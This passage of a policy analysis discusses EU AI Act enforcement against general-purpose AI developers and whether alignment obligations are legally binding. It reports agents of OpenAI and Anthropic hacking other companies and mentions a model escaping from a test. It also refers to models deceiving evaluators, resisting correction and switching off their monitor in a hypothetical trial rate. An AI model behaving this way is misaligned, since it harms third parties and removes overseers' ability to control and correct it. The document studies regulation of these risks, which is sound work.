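According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that developers should "get their advanced models under control" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly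 in connection with specific incidents. Regnier also called the Act "fully enforced", but this is true, at most, of the rules for general-purpose models, since the rules for hiring tools do not apply yet.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

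Companies could argue that the chapter concerns models on the EU market, and that a model that escapes from a test may not be on sale anywhere. Against this, the Commission could cite Article 55, which covers risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The Code's definition of loss of control is also open to dispute, because an agent that breaks into another company's computers is not under reliable direction, but its developer may still be able to shut it down.

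### Whether alignment is now part of EU law

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, counts the Code among several recent "legal frameworks" that place loss-of-control obligations on developers. The law firm Paul Weiss stresses that the Code creates no legally binding obligations and only helps companies meet those they already have.

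Paul Weiss is right about the Code's legal status. The Apollo researchers use "legal frameworks" loosely, since their examples also include a bill that two American senators had introduced. The Commission could not fine OpenAI just for ignoring the Code's list of propensities, and would have to prove that the company had breached the Act.

Article 55 obliges every developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate such risks, whether or not it has signed anything, so loss of control is not necessarily an optional subject for these companies. A developer that left it out would have to explain why a danger named in the recitals, and assessed by most of its competitors, did not apply to its own model. That would be difficult after the incidents of 2026. However, no court has yet ruled on the question, and the recital refers cautiously to a "need to pay attention" to these risks.

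The view that alignment remains voluntary is much stronger on the question of how aligned a model must be. No binding text limits how often a model may deceive its evaluators or resist correction, or requires its learned goals to match the stated ones. Signatories choose their own limits, and non-signatories also choose their own methods. The AI Office can challenge these choices, but it has no harmonised standard to measure them against. If a developer finds that its model switches off the monitor in 12 of 1,000 trials, Article 55 obliges it to take the risk seriously, but neither the developer nor the AI Office can look up whether that rate is too high.
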